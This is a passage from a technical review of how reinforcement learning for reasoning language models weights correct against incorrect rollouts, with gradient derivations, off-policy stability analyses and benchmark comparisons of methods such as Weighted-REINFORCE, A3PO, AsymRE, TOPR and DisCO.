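| Second | 30% | 18.4% | 44.1% |
| Third | 10% | 7.5% | 12.0% |

Raising the probability of a likely token takes probability from every alternative, including those that would also have led to a correct answer. Lowering it flattens the distribution by returning probability to the alternatives, mostly to those that were already plausible. Squeezing occurs instead when the lowered token was already unlikely. Because a model mostly samples likely tokens, flattening should be more common on fresh rollouts.

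Zhu and colleagues list three advantages of the negative signal. It barely changes the probabilities of tokens the model is nearly certain of, so correct grammar inside a wrong answer is preserved. It redistributes probability according to the probabilities the model already assigns. And it stops when the model stops making mistakes. The first advantage isn't specific to the negative signal, since the factor 1 − π_y shrinks positive updates just as much. The third does distinguish the two signals, because a problem the model always solves produces no negative updates, but positive-only training keeps updating on it.

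To combine the two signals, Zhu and colleagues kept w− at 1 and cut w+ to 0.1. They call this Weighted-REINFORCE, after REINFORCE, the original policy-gradient algorithm. It matched PPO's accuracy on MATH, kept nearly all the coverage of negative-only training, and avoided the late decline (last row of the first table). Its lead over negative-only training on AIME 2025 at pass@256 is only one problem out of 30.

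### Models that need both signals

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, agree that correct rollouts sharpen what a model already does and that wrong ones encourage exploration, but they disagree that one signal is enough. They repeated the one-sided runs on three base models, with more problems and 300 training steps. They compared these runs with two-sided training using DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty and skips prompts whose rollouts are all right or all wrong.

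The outcome depended on the model:

- Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had seen much mathematics before, improved with either signal alone, though less than with both. Negative-only training matched DAPO at pass@32 but did not beat it.
- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a distilled model (one trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning), got worse with either signal alone and improved only with both.
- Qwen3-8B-Base went wrong in two different ways. With correct rollouts only, its answers grew shorter until it guessed the result without any reasoning. With wrong rollouts only, its reward fluctuated without progress and it began to produce garbled text.

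The garbled text is what one would expect if training keeps taking probability away from likely tokens without indicating which tokens should gain it. It also makes another of Tang and colleagues' measurements harder to interpret. They measured "discovery" by counting the short word sequences in a rollout that had never appeared before, and negative-only training scored highest. Gibberish contains many new sequences, so a high score does not necessarily indicate new reasoning.

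They then varied the ratio w+/w− on Qwen2.5-Math-7B by multiplying one signal's advantages by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5. A larger w+ made the training reward rise faster and entropy fall, and a larger w− had the opposite effect. Validation results were best at w+/w− = 0.5.

Halving the weight of correct rollouts in DAPO is nearly equivalent to Weighted-REINFORCE's factor of 0.1 on easy problems, but it leaves correct rollouts with far more weight on hard ones. DAPO normalizes rewards within each group, as GRPO does, so a correct rollout already has (1 − p)/p times the weight of a wrong one, where p is the solve rate. At a solve rate of 80%, this ratio is 1/4, and halving it gives 1/8, which is close to 0.1. At 20%, the ratio is 4, and halving it gives 2.

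Tang and colleagues' own method, A3PO, changes the weights of individual tokens. It strengthens the updates on the least likely 20% of tokens in correct rollouts and on the most likely 20% in wrong ones. Both kinds of update flatten the distribution. The multiplier is

max(2 − 0.005 · s, 1)

where s is the training step, so it falls from 2 to 1 over the first 200 steps. The decline is there because the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Extra weight on wrong rollouts widened this gap, which can make training collapse.

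| Method (average of five benchmarks) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-8B-Base | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.0 | 42.5 | 58.9 |
| DAPO | 36.3 | 44.1 | 60.1 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 37.4 | 45.3 | 60.9 |
| A3PO | 40.4 | 48.7 | 63.4 |

On Qwen3-8B-Base, A3PO averaged 53.2 on the three mathematics benchmarks. Leaving out either group of tokens lowered the average by 2.4 points, and keeping the multiplier at its starting value lowered it by 1.4. Tang and colleagues tested every fifth step and reported the checkpoint with the best average on these same benchmarks, which inflates the scores of all the methods. Even so, weighting the negative signal more heavily helped on all three models, including the two that negative-only training had harmed.

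### Why the ratio should not matter

All of this is odd, because the earlier formula for expected reward implies that the ratio should not affect the direction of training. Writing out the gradients shows that this holds for one-sided training too. Take one prompt with solve rate p, and let q = 1 − p. Write ∇S for the average of ∇ log π over correct responses and ∇F for its average over wrong ones. If a correct rollout has weight w+ and a wrong one −w−, the expected update is

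w+ · p∇S − w− · q∇F

Two facts simplify it. The solve rate is the total probability of the correct responses, and the gradient of a probability is that probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

∇p = p∇S

And ∇ log π averages to zero over the model's own samples, which means p∇S + q∇F = 0, or

−q∇F = p∇S = ∇p

Substituting both gives

w+ · p∇S − w− · q∇F = (w+ + w−) · ∇p

The expected update points toward a higher solve rate whatever the ratio of positive to negative weight. Training on only correct answers, only incorrect answers or any mix of the two changes only the length of the expected step. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien et al., 2026) accordingly lists Weighted-REINFORCE among the methods that optimize plain pass@1.

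To check the identity on a small example, suppose a model answers A, which is correct, with probability 0.2, and B and C, which are both wrong, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3. The gradient of log π with respect to the logits of A, B and C is (0.8, −0.5, −0.3) when the answer is A, (−0.2, 0.5, −0.3) when it is B, and (−0.2, −0.5, 0.7) when it is C.

- Correct rollouts only: 0.2 · (0.8, −0.5, −0.3) = (0.16, −0.10, −0.06)
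- Wrong rollouts only: −0.5 · (−0.2, 0.5, −0.3) − 0.3 · (−0.2, −0.5, 0.7) = (0.16, −0.10, −0.06)

The two updates are identical. With w+ = 0.1 and w− = 1, the update is the same again but 1.1 times as long.

Learning from only correct or only incorrect rollouts also has the same expected effect on the variety of answers. If several correct answers exist, the expected update in both cases raises each one's logit by q times its current probability, so the most common correct answer gains most and the rare ones fall behind. The token-level account in the second table correctly describes single updates, but the difference between flattening and sharpening disappears when averaged over all rollouts.

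In classification, a weight changes which model is best because the classifier cannot influence the labels. Whether a patient has pneumonia does not depend on the model's prediction, and the weight sets how much errors on patients with pneumonia count relative to errors on patients without it. A policy, however, produces the responses that the verifier checks. Under any positive weights, the best policy makes as many responses correct as possible, even if the model is too small to solve every problem. The classical prediction that a weight moves the decision threshold by a known amount therefore does not apply here.

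### Where the differences can come from

The cleanest evidence that the ratio matters anyway comes from *AGPO* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a study by two Chinese universities and the online retailer JD. It tests REINFORCE, which gives correct and incorrect answers a weight of 1 each, and Weighted-REINFORCE, which lowers the weight on correct answers (w+) to 0.1. Both ran on Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a KL penalty and with the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, so only w+ differed. On MATH, equal weights reached 74.1% at pass@1 and 92.3% at pass@256, while the reduced w+ reached 76.3% and 96.6%. With equal weights, entropy fell almost to zero, and the scores were close to what Zhu and colleagues got from correct rollouts alone.

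The derivation assumes an average over unlimited samples and a plain gradient step, and practice departs from both.

**Finite samples.** Changing the ratio of positive to negative weight is the same as changing a constant baseline, which affects how noisy the updates are. With rewards of 1 and 0, the baseline is 0 for positive-only training, 0.5 for equal weights, 0.91 for Weighted-REINFORCE and 1 for negative-only training. If correct and wrong rollouts move the model about equally far, updates are least noisy when the baseline equals the solve rate. In the example above, with one rollout per update, the variance is 4 times the squared length of the average update when training on correct rollouts only, and nearly 10 times when training on wrong ones only. When the model solves most problems, negative-only training tends to be less noisy. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 63% of MATH problems before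 training and more as training went on, which probably favoured negative-only training in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

Noise can also make a model's solutions less varied. Suppose a model always solves a certain problem, using algebra half the time and geometry the other half. Negative-only training makes no updates on this problem because the model never gets it wrong. Positive-only training makes whichever method the model sampled more likely. These updates cancel on average, but over many steps the model can drift far toward one method by chance, and nothing in the training corrects the drift.

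PPO and its descendants take several update steps on each batch and use clipping to stop pushing a token once its probability has changed by a set proportion, 20% in Zhu and colleagues' runs. In a correct answer, a token with a probability of 1% can therefore rise only to about 1.2% per batch, while one at 80% can rise to 96%. In a wrong answer, a 90% token can fall to 72%. Clipping therefore holds back rare correct tokens but still lets negative training flatten the distribution where the model is confident. The later steps also use rollouts from a slightly older version of the model, a mismatch that is much larger with stored answers. Zhu and colleagues took 4 steps per batch and Tang and colleagues 16, which may be part of why their one-sided runs were less stable.

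**The optimizer.** Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so the overall scale of the weights nearly drops out and the noise affects how far each parameter moves. Tang and colleagues found that weights of 2 and 1 behaved much like weights of 1 and 0.5. In the expected gradient the total sets the size of the step and the ratio does nothing, so their result is the reverse of the plain theory. (Adam can also shift tokens that the model never sampled, an effect that matters for weights that change during training.)

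Dropping one signal halves the total weight w+ + w−, which makes any KL penalty relatively stronger. This can't explain much of the results here, because most of the runs had no KL penalty, and one with β = 0.001 would barely limit the solve rate of a fully trained policy.

Part of the ratio's apparent effect in Tang and colleagues' sweep may also come from a shift in emphasis between prompts, because normalized advantages aren't constant weights. Under the GRPO formula given earlier, prompts with solve rates of 90% and 10% count equally before w− is changed, but doubling w− makes the 90% prompt count about 1.7 times as much as the 10% prompt.

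### When only the failures are certain

The same algebra is also relevant to an argument for negative-only training that doesn't depend on variety. Many verifiers can prove an answer wrong but not right. For example, a program that passes its tests may still have bugs that the tests miss. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, tested two Qwen3 models and found that between 20% and 67% of the programs that passed public tests were wrong, depending on the benchmark. They argue that training should therefore never reward a pass.

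But the identity holds for any two outcomes, including "accepted" and "rejected". Making rejected answers less likely makes accepted ones more likely, including faulty programs that pass the tests, and on average it favors those programs as much as rewarding them would. Training only on rejected answers therefore does not by itself remove the incentive to exploit weak tests.

Their method, NOPO, did better in practice. Across code, logic and mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-4B averaged 52.9% at pass@16 with NOPO, 50.7% with Weighted-REINFORCE and 48.9% with GRPO. Qwen3-8B averaged 52.1%, 48.8% and 48.3%. However, NOPO does not use constant weights. It reduces the push on a rejected answer once that answer has become less likely than under the reference model. It also multiplies each prompt's updates by the share of its rollouts that passed, so a group in which every rollout failed contributes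 nothing. The second rule exists because such a group shows what to avoid but not where the probability should go. In the derivation, wrong rollouts point toward success with a strength of p/q relative to correct ones. At a solve rate of 1%, that is 1/99, which is easily lost in noise.

### Beyond the training problems

Part of the original case for negative signals was that a model that keeps several ways of solving a problem might generalize better to new ones. Zhu and colleagues tested their models only on mathematics. The models improved on AIME and AMC, two contests outside the training set, but those problems resemble the ones in MATH.

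After training models on mathematics, Tang and colleagues tested them on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Weighted-REINFORCE beat DAPO by 1.2 to 1.6 points on GPQA and by 0.7 to 1.4 on LiveCodeBench. A3PO beat DAPO by 3.6 to 4.5 points on GPQA and by about 4 on LiveCodeBench. These gains are about as large as those on mathematics, so the benefit of giving more weight to negative signals doesn't seem confined to the subject of training. The comparisons are all between trained models, though, so they don't show how much any model improved on the original in science or programming.

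On the distilled model, negative-only training gave a lower training reward than positive-only training but better validation accuracy. That fits the idea that correct rollouts encourage a model to memorize its own solutions. However, the comparison is between two models that both ended up worse than they started. For programming, Xu, He and colleagues report that NOPO's advantage persisted when they trained on one set of contest problems and tested on others.

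All these methods depend on what the base model can already do. In the JD study, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct almost never solved an AIME 2025 problem on the first attempt. No method helped it much, and after training it solved fewer problems within 256 attempts than it had before.

### A search-advertising task at JD

JD's own method, AGPO, gives a rollout with reward r of +1 or −1 the advantage

(r − μ) / √(σ² + δ²), minus a further 1 if the rollout is wrong

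where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and δ is a constant, set to 2. If two of eight rollouts are correct, each correct one gets +0.69 and each wrong one −1.23. If six are correct, the figures are +0.23 and −1.69. Groups with only correct rollouts produce no update, while groups with only wrong ones still get −1 each, the opposite of NOPO's choice.

In a large group, the two weights always add up to between 1.89 and 2, so by the derivation AGPO's expected update is almost exactly that of REINFORCE with equal weights. Yet AGPO reached 30.1% pass@1 on AIME 2024, while REINFORCE reached 24.7%. The difference must come from noise, clipping or the optimizer. Larger values of δ make the method more negative, and raising δ from 2 to 5 followed the usual pattern, changing pass@256 little but lowering pass@1 on all five mathematics benchmarks.

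The industrial task was to judge how well a product matches a shopper's search. An 8-billion-parameter model reasons about the search and the product, then labels the match irrelevant, partially relevant or fully relevant. JD trained the model on 90,000 human-labelled examples and evaluated it on 20,000.

| Model | Irrelevant products among those labelled fully relevant | Pass@1 | Pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
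| Before training | 7.2% | 78.0% | 84.2% |
| GRPO | 5.8% | 80.2% | 83.7% |
| AGPO | 5.4% | 80.5% | 85.0% |

On a task with human labels, as in mathematics, GRPO improves accuracy but slightly reduces coverage, while AGPO improves both. But the accuracy gap between the two methods is small enough to be due to chance. Pass@4 is also a weak measure of coverage with only three labels, because random guessing would include the right one in four attempts about 80% of the time.

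JD then used the AGPO model to relabel 40 million pairs and trained a small, fast model on them for live use. In a two-day test against the existing system, clicks per impression rose by 0.22%, advertising revenue per thousand impressions by 0.50% and the value of goods sold by 0.21%. JD did not test a version trained on labels from GRPO, so these results support the pipeline as a whole but do not isolate the effect of the choice of weights.

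The task would also have suited ordinary cost-sensitive learning. JD shows only products labelled fully relevant, so giving that label to an irrelevant product is a worse mistake than rejecting a good one. AGPO penalizes every wrong label in a group equally. A larger penalty for the worse mistake would create a third outcome. The cancellation would then fail, and the weight could change the model's decisions as the classical theory describes.

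## Learning from stored answers, where negative examples can destabilize training

When a task involves running code or browsing the web, checking one answer can take minutes or hours, and strictly on-policy training uses each answer for only one step. Developers therefore often reuse answers from an older version of the model or from a different model. With these stored answers, the ratio of w+ to w− affects where training ends up, whereas with fresh rollouts it affects only the length of the expected step.

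The on-policy result depends on ∇ log π averaging to zero over the model's own samples. Over answers from another model μ, the average is instead the gradient of imitation, which makes everything in the stored data more probable, good and bad alike. If the advantage is r − V, lowering the baseline V by δ adds

δ · E_μ[ ∇ log π(y|x) ]

to the expected update. This term is zero when π equals μ, but generally not once the two models differ.

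### A negative term without a limit

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, analyse the simplest case, with rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline. Training on stored answers then maximizes

Σ_good μ(y) · log π(y) − Σ_bad μ(y) · log π(y)

The first sum pulls the policy toward the stored good answers and can never exceed zero, because log-probabilities are never positive. The second term has no upper limit, so training can improve the objective forever by driving the log-probability of a single bad answer toward minus infinity. In on-policy training, this pressure fades because the model rarely samples an answer it has already made unlikely, but a stored answer stays in the data however unlikely it becomes.

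In two-class cross-entropy, the loss on a negative example is −log(1 − s), where s is the predicted probability that the example is positive. This loss can't go below zero, and reducing s from 1% to 0.01% lowers it by only 0.01. But the same reduction in the probability of a bad stored answer improves the objective above by 4.6, and so does each further hundredfold reduction. When the classes overlap, positive examples also push s back up, so cross-entropy has a finite optimum for any positive weights.

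Le Roux and colleagues tested this on GSM8K. They sampled 16 answers from Llama 3 8B for each of 7,473 training problems, then trained the model on those answers for one pass with no KL penalty. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, and most of the model's output was degenerate by the end. As with likelihood displacement in DPO, the probability removed from bad answers does not necessarily go to good ones. PPO avoided the collapse but made little progress, because clipping soon stopped most of the stored answers from contributing to the updates. Training on the good answers alone was stable but produced clearly lower accuracy than a method that also used the bad ones safely.

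### Where the baseline has to lie

*Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) keeps the negative signal but shifts weight toward the positive one. Its method, AsymRE, uses the advantage r − V with an adjustable V. With rewards of 1 and 0, w+ = 1 − V and w− = V, so raising V from 0 to 1 moves training from positive-only to negative-only.

The theorem covers a policy over a finite list of responses, each with its own logit. V^μ is the average reward of the stored data.

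- If V is below V^μ, training converges to π(y) = max(μ(y) · (r(y) − V) − τ, 0) / (V^μ − V), where τ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The average reward is at least as high as in the stored data. Several responses can survive, and the number of survivors shrinks as V rises.
- If V equals V^μ, only the response with the highest μ(y) · (r(y) − V) survives, except in the case of ties.
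- If V is above V^μ, the policy again generally collapses onto one response, and which one can depend on where training starts.

If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, V^μ is the share p of stored answers that are correct, and V^μ − V equals w+ · p − w− · (1 − p). Training is therefore in the safe region when correct answers have more total weight than wrong ones.

A three-response example from Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, shows what can go wrong. The responses earn 0, 0.8 and 1, and they make up 30%, 60% and 10% of the stored data, so V^μ is 0.58. Arnal and colleagues' formula gives these final policies:

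| | Reward 0 | Reward 0.8 | Reward 1 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored data | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.58 |
| V = 0 | 0% | 83% | 17% | 0.83 |
| V = 0.3 | 0% | 91% | 9% | 0.82 |
| V = 0.4 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.80 |
| V = 0.58 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.80 |

Subtracting the average reward is harmless on fresh rollouts, but here it makes the policy settle on the second-best response because that response is more common in the data. The policy already loses the best response with a baseline of V = 0.4, well below V^μ. A baseline below V^μ therefore guarantees improvement on the stored data, but doesn't guarantee that training will find the best response.

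This loss matters more when developers periodically replace the stored data with answers from the improved model, because a response that has disappeared can't return. If the best response survives, each new round multiplies its odds against the second-best by 1.4 at V = 0.3 but only 1.25 at V = 0, so a very low baseline is safe but slow. Arnal and colleagues saw the same trade-off in a simulation with 100 responses and V^μ near 0.54. Within one round, higher baselines gave better results almost up to V^μ, but over 40 rounds, baselines of 0.5 or less did better than 0.525 and 0.54.

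### Collapse in language models

Arnal and colleagues then trained Llama models with 8 and 3 billion parameters and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH and on 142,000 problems from NuminaMath, a collection of competition mathematics. Each prompt had eight answers, each with a reward of +1 or −1. The model that wrote the answers was updated only every 250 training steps, and the loss had no KL penalty. The baseline was the average reward of the prompt's eight answers plus a shift δV, so the critical value was δV = 0 for every prompt.

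When δV was negative, training accuracy rose as δV approached zero, and test accuracy showed a weaker version of the same trend. When δV was zero or positive, both collapsed. The collapse came at the very end of the run when δV was exactly zero, and earlier as δV increased. In a repeat with Llama 8B, all seven runs at zero collapsed, while training was more stable at −0.1, the value Arnal and colleagues recommend.

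That shift is small. At a solve rate of 50%, it gives a correct answer an advantage of +1.1 and a wrong one −0.9. But if all eight answers to a hard prompt are wrong, each still gets +0.1, so training slightly reinforces those mistakes.

The theorem explains only part of the collapse. When answers are simply right or wrong, the policy at V = V^μ keeps only the most common correct response, so it loses variety but not accuracy. Arnal and colleagues suggest that a language model needs variety to handle many different prompts. The unlimited negative term may also contribute directly. Eight samples cover very few of the possible answers, and all prompts share the same parameters, so continuing to lower the probability of stored mistakes can damage the model's predictions for text that was never in the data.

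Le Roux and colleagues seem to contradict the advice to use a small shift because they and Arnal and colleagues mean different things by stability. Le Roux and colleagues show that a baseline guarantees a bounded objective only if it is low enough to leave no negative advantages, at which point the model learns nothing from its mistakes. In Arnal and colleagues' proof, the distribution over all responses converges when V is below V^μ, but the log-probabilities of wrong answers can still fall without limit. A small shift is therefore a practical safeguard for runs of limited length, but it does not bound those log-probabilities.

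In Arnal and colleagues' own off-policy comparisons, AsymRE was faster than GRPO and reached higher final accuracy. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports mixed results from an outside test. AsymRE averaged 48.4% on seven mathematics benchmarks and GRPO 46.4%, but GRPO did better on the three contest benchmarks, including by 4.5 points on AMC23 and 4.3 on AIME 2025. The test used only one setting for the baseline, so tuning might change the result.

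### The shift as imitation

Adding a constant δ to every answer's group-relative advantage (r minus the group mean) amounts to ordinary training plus δ times imitation of all the stored answers, as Yao and colleagues pointed out. The imitation keeps the policy close to the model that wrote those answers.

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, connect this with pessimism, a principle from reinforcement learning on fixed datasets. A learner's estimates are least reliable for behaviour that is rare in the data, so it should assume the worst there. They prove that training with the shift does nearly as well as any policy the data cover well. Without the shift, their guarantee requires data that cover every policy the model could become. The right shift is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, so a dataset 100 times as large needs a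 tenth of the shift. A constant shift of −0.1 would then be too cautious on large datasets.

Both guarantees require a KL penalty, which Arnal and colleagues' runs lacked. With the penalty, reward minus the KL term is the same for every response at the optimum, so subtracting the group mean makes every advantage zero and training can stop. Without the penalty, some advantages remain nonzero even for the best policy, and off-policy updates can push the model away from it. The collapse at δV = 0 is therefore consistent with the theory. Cao and colleagues do not experimentally compare their shift with a tuned weight.

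### Weakening negative updates as they take effect

The method that Le Roux and colleagues propose, TOPR, limits the negative term directly. It multiplies the update on each bad answer by

min(π(y)/μ(y), 1)

and leaves good answers at full weight. A bad answer that has become a tenth as probable as when it was written gets a tenth of the push. Its contribution to the objective becomes −π(y)/μ(y), which can't rise above zero, so there is no longer any reward for making an unlikely answer ever more unlikely.

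With that limit in place, the best balance was strongly negative. Le Roux and colleagues built two GSM8K datasets of 50,000 answers, one with 10% correct answers and one with 50%, and varied the baseline to change the share of the total weight on correct answers. Accuracy peaked at a share of 10 to 20% for both datasets and dropped markedly above 50%. On MATH the best share was also 10 to 20%. For the balanced dataset, a share of 10% means rewards of +0.2 and −1.8. AsymRE would be deep in its unstable region there, since it needs more than half the total weight on correct answers. The stored negatives evidently contain useful information, and their danger comes from the missing limit more than from their weight. (The shares describe the weights before tapering, which reduces the negative part as training goes on.)

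Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, taper by how unlikely the current policy finds an answer, without comparing it with the model that wrote it. If D = −log π(y), the weight on a bad answer is

exp(−λ · max(0, D − D₀)/c)

where D₀ is a threshold and λ and c set the rate of decline. Bad answers that the model might still give keep their full weight. In their analysis, the probability of a repeatedly penalized response falls exponentially without the taper and much more slowly, as a power of the number of steps, with it.

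The DRPO method was tested on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines four numbers to reach a target. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct was trained on a fixed set of correct and incorrect answers.

| Treatment of bad answers | Pass@8 |
|---|---|
| Dropped | 14.0% |
| One fixed weight, tuned | 14.2% |
| AsymRE | 14.4% |
| Variant of TOPR | 14.4% |
| DRPO | 15.7% |

Of these studies, only this one compares an adaptive rule with a tuned fixed weight on bad answers. The 1.5-point lead is weak evidence because it comes from two random seeds and the best setting in each sweep. Another, more gradual taper reached 13.6%, less than the fixed weight. DRPO's advantage over the TOPR variant also nearly vanished when each model gave only its most likely answer (7.6% against 7.5%).

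Huo and colleagues' strongest causal evidence comes from a simulated task with continuous actions. Removing the penalties on distant bad actions prevented collapse, while removing those on nearby ones did not. Shrinking all negative updates by the same factor also prevented collapse. But in that setting, the push grows with an action's distance. For text, the push on a token's logit levels off at a fixed size, so distant mistakes should be less destructive.

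### Dropping mistakes or upweighting successes

Yao and colleagues tested two simpler corrections. RED-DROP discards wrong answers at random until a prompt has at most as many wrong answers as correct ones, then recomputes the advantages. RED-WEIGHT keeps every answer and multiplies each answer's update by exp(A), where A is that answer's advantage.

When two of eight answers are correct, the advantages without normalization are +0.75 for each correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one, a ratio of 3 to 1. RED-DROP keeps only two of the six wrong answers, so the advantages become +0.5 and −0.5. Each wrong answer had a one-in-three chance of being kept, so its average weight is 0.17, and the ratio is still 3 to 1. On average, RED-DROP's only effect is to give more weight to prompts with few correct answers, but it also makes the updates noisier.

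RED-WEIGHT does change the balance. With rewards of 1 and 0, a correct answer's advantage is 1 higher than a wrong one's, so its multiplier is e (about 2.7) times as large on every prompt. The total weight on correct answers becomes 2.7 times that on wrong ones, which puts training on the safe side of V^μ. RED-WEIGHT is therefore close to a fixed weight in this case, even though its formula looks adaptive.

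On GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, both methods performed about as well as REINFORCE with a wide clipping range. RED-WEIGHT also earned higher rewards than GRPO in a larger experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model. Yao and colleagues did not compare either method with a tuned fixed weight. Plain REINFORCE collapsed on stale data, but clipping prevented this with or without a correction for the change in policy, which supports the importance of limiting negative updates.

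### The classical threshold off-policy

The cost threshold still applies off-policy, but its role changes. As in KTO, the net weight on a stored response is positive only if the share p of favourable judgements exceeds w− / (w+ + w−). Under AsymRE with V below V^μ, a response below this threshold disappears from the policy entirely. The first prediction from classification, that weights move a decision point by a known amount, therefore holds for the point below which responses are certain to be eliminated.

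The prediction that the distortion is known and reversible holds only if every stored response clears the threshold. In that case, training multiplies each response's probability by (r − V)/(V^μ − V), and dividing by this factor restores the original. Weighted cross-entropy does not require this condition. With a consistent verifier, a wrong answer has p = 0 and fails to clear the threshold for any positive w−, so training permanently erases its original probability.

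Inverse-count weighting performs worst on stored answers. It gives positive and negative examples equal total weight, which puts V exactly at V^μ, where the collapse begins if there is no KL penalty and no limit on the negative updates. KTO can use nearly equal totals on stored data because its loss reduces the push on disliked responses that have already become unlikely. The effect of the weights fades with longer training in image classifiers that fit all their examples, but it does not fade here. More steps on the same stored answers bring the policy closer to the outcome the ratio determines.

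## Methods borrowed from imbalanced classification for prompts with few correct answers

On a hard prompt, a model may write a hundred wrong answers for every correct one. Classification researchers would call this class imbalance, and several teams have applied remedies for it to reinforcement learning. Some remedies reweight whole prompts, while others reweight correct answers against wrong ones within a prompt. On fresh rollouts, the ratio of the weight on correct answers (w+) to the weight on wrong ones (w−) affects only the length of a prompt's expected step. Prompt weights, however, change the direction of training, because they affect which prompts improve at the expense of others.

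### The prompt weight inside GRPO

GRPO contains a prompt weight that nobody chose, as Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DisCO*, showed. At solve rate p, multiplying the size of each advantage by the share of rollouts that receive it gives two totals:

p · √((1 − p)/p) = √(p(1 − p)) for correct answers

(1 − p) · √(p/(1 − p)) = √(p(1 − p)) for wrong answers

The totals are equal, so GRPO in effect maximizes

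√(p(1 − p)) · (average score of correct answers − average score of wrong answers)

where an answer's score rises with the probability the model gives it. The factor in front sets how much the prompt counts.

| Method | Prompt weight | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | √(p(1 − p)) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Dr. GRPO | p(1 − p) | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| DisCO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

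Li and colleagues call this a difficulty bias, because training concentrates on prompts the model solves about half the time and neglects hard and easy ones. Dr. GRPO makes the bias worse in relative terms, although they say it reduces it. A prompt with a solve rate of 50% counts 1.7 times as much as one at 10% under GRPO, and 2.8 times as much under Dr. GRPO.

Two other papers seem to say the opposite. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) both describe GRPO as emphasizing hard prompts, with a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)). The two descriptions agree once the units are clear. These papers weight ∇p, the gradient of the solve rate, while Li and colleagues weight the comparison between correct and wrong answers. With q = 1 − p, the identities p∇S = ∇p and −q∇F = ∇p give

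∇S − ∇F = ∇p/p + ∇p/q = ∇p/(pq)

and multiplying by √(pq) leaves ∇p/√(pq). GRPO therefore values an extra percentage point more at a solve rate of 10% than at 50%. But ∇p is usually small on hard prompts, so the push there still comes out smaller.

The weight on ∇p also determines what each method maximizes, leaving aside clipping and corrections for answer length. A weight of 1 (Dr. GRPO) maximizes the average solve rate, a weight of 1/p maximizes the average of log p, and a weight of 1/(pq) (DisCO's equal weighting) maximizes the average log-odds of a correct answer. All three objectives increase with p, so with enough training, a model that could solve every prompt would do so under any of them. As with classifiers, the weights matter when the model cannot avoid some errors or runs out of training time.

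### AUC and the most probable wrong answers

GRPO's comparison of correct and wrong answers resembles ROC-AUC, which for a single prompt is the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one. GRPO replaces the binary test of whether the correct answer scores higher with the difference between the two scores, which has a useful gradient.

When there are many wrong answers, AUC can be high even if the model prefers a wrong one. In an example from Li and colleagues, one correct answer scores 0.5, one wrong answer scores 0.9, and 99 other wrong answers score 0.001. The AUC is 0.99 because the correct answer outscores 99 of the 100 wrong ones. Partial AUC compares correct answers only with the highest-scoring wrong ones. If it includes only the top wrong answer, it is 0 in this example.

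DisCO approximates partial AUC with distributionally robust optimization, which trains against an unfavourable mixture of the data instead of the mixture in the sample. A KL charge of strength τ keeps the two mixtures close. The solution gives wrong answer i, with score s_i, the weight

exp(s_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ)

In the example, equal weighting gives the top wrong answer 1% of the negative weight. With τ = 1 it gets 2.4%, and with τ = 0.1 it gets 99%. The weights always sum to 1, so the method redistributes weight among the wrong answers without changing the balance between w+ and w−.

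This problem may be less serious for a policy than for a classifier, because a policy samples its own examples. If it gives one wrong answer a high probability, that answer should appear often among the rollouts and receive a larger total penalty. But long solutions rarely repeat word for word, so the same mistake can be spread over many different texts.

### Where DisCO's gains come from

DisCO also removes clipping and uses a penalty to limit how far each update moves the model. The penalty is 1,000 · max(KL − 0.0001, 0)², where KL measures the distance from the model that generated the rollouts. It is zero until KL exceeds 0.0001, whereas an ordinary KL penalty applies at any distance above zero.

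Li and colleagues trained two distilled reasoning models on about 40,300 mathematics problems, sampling eight answers of up to 8,000 tokens for each problem. DisCO can score an answer by the average log-probability of its tokens or by the average ratio of their new probabilities to their old ones. The table gives the average percent accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
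|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.6 | 51.3 |
| Dr. GRPO | 44.3 | 57.5 |
| GRPO | 45.7 | 59.2 |
| TRPA | 47.0 | 57.8 |
| DAPO | 47.3 | 57.0 |
| DisCO, probability ratio | 52.4 | 62.7 |
| DisCO, log-probability | 53.3 | 62.5 |

For the 1.5B model, the paper's main reported gains are 7 percentage points over GRPO and 6 over DAPO. The 7B model's lead over GRPO is about half as large. The DAPO runs omitted DAPO's rule of replacing prompts whose rollouts are all right or all wrong, because this would have roughly tripled the amount of sampling.

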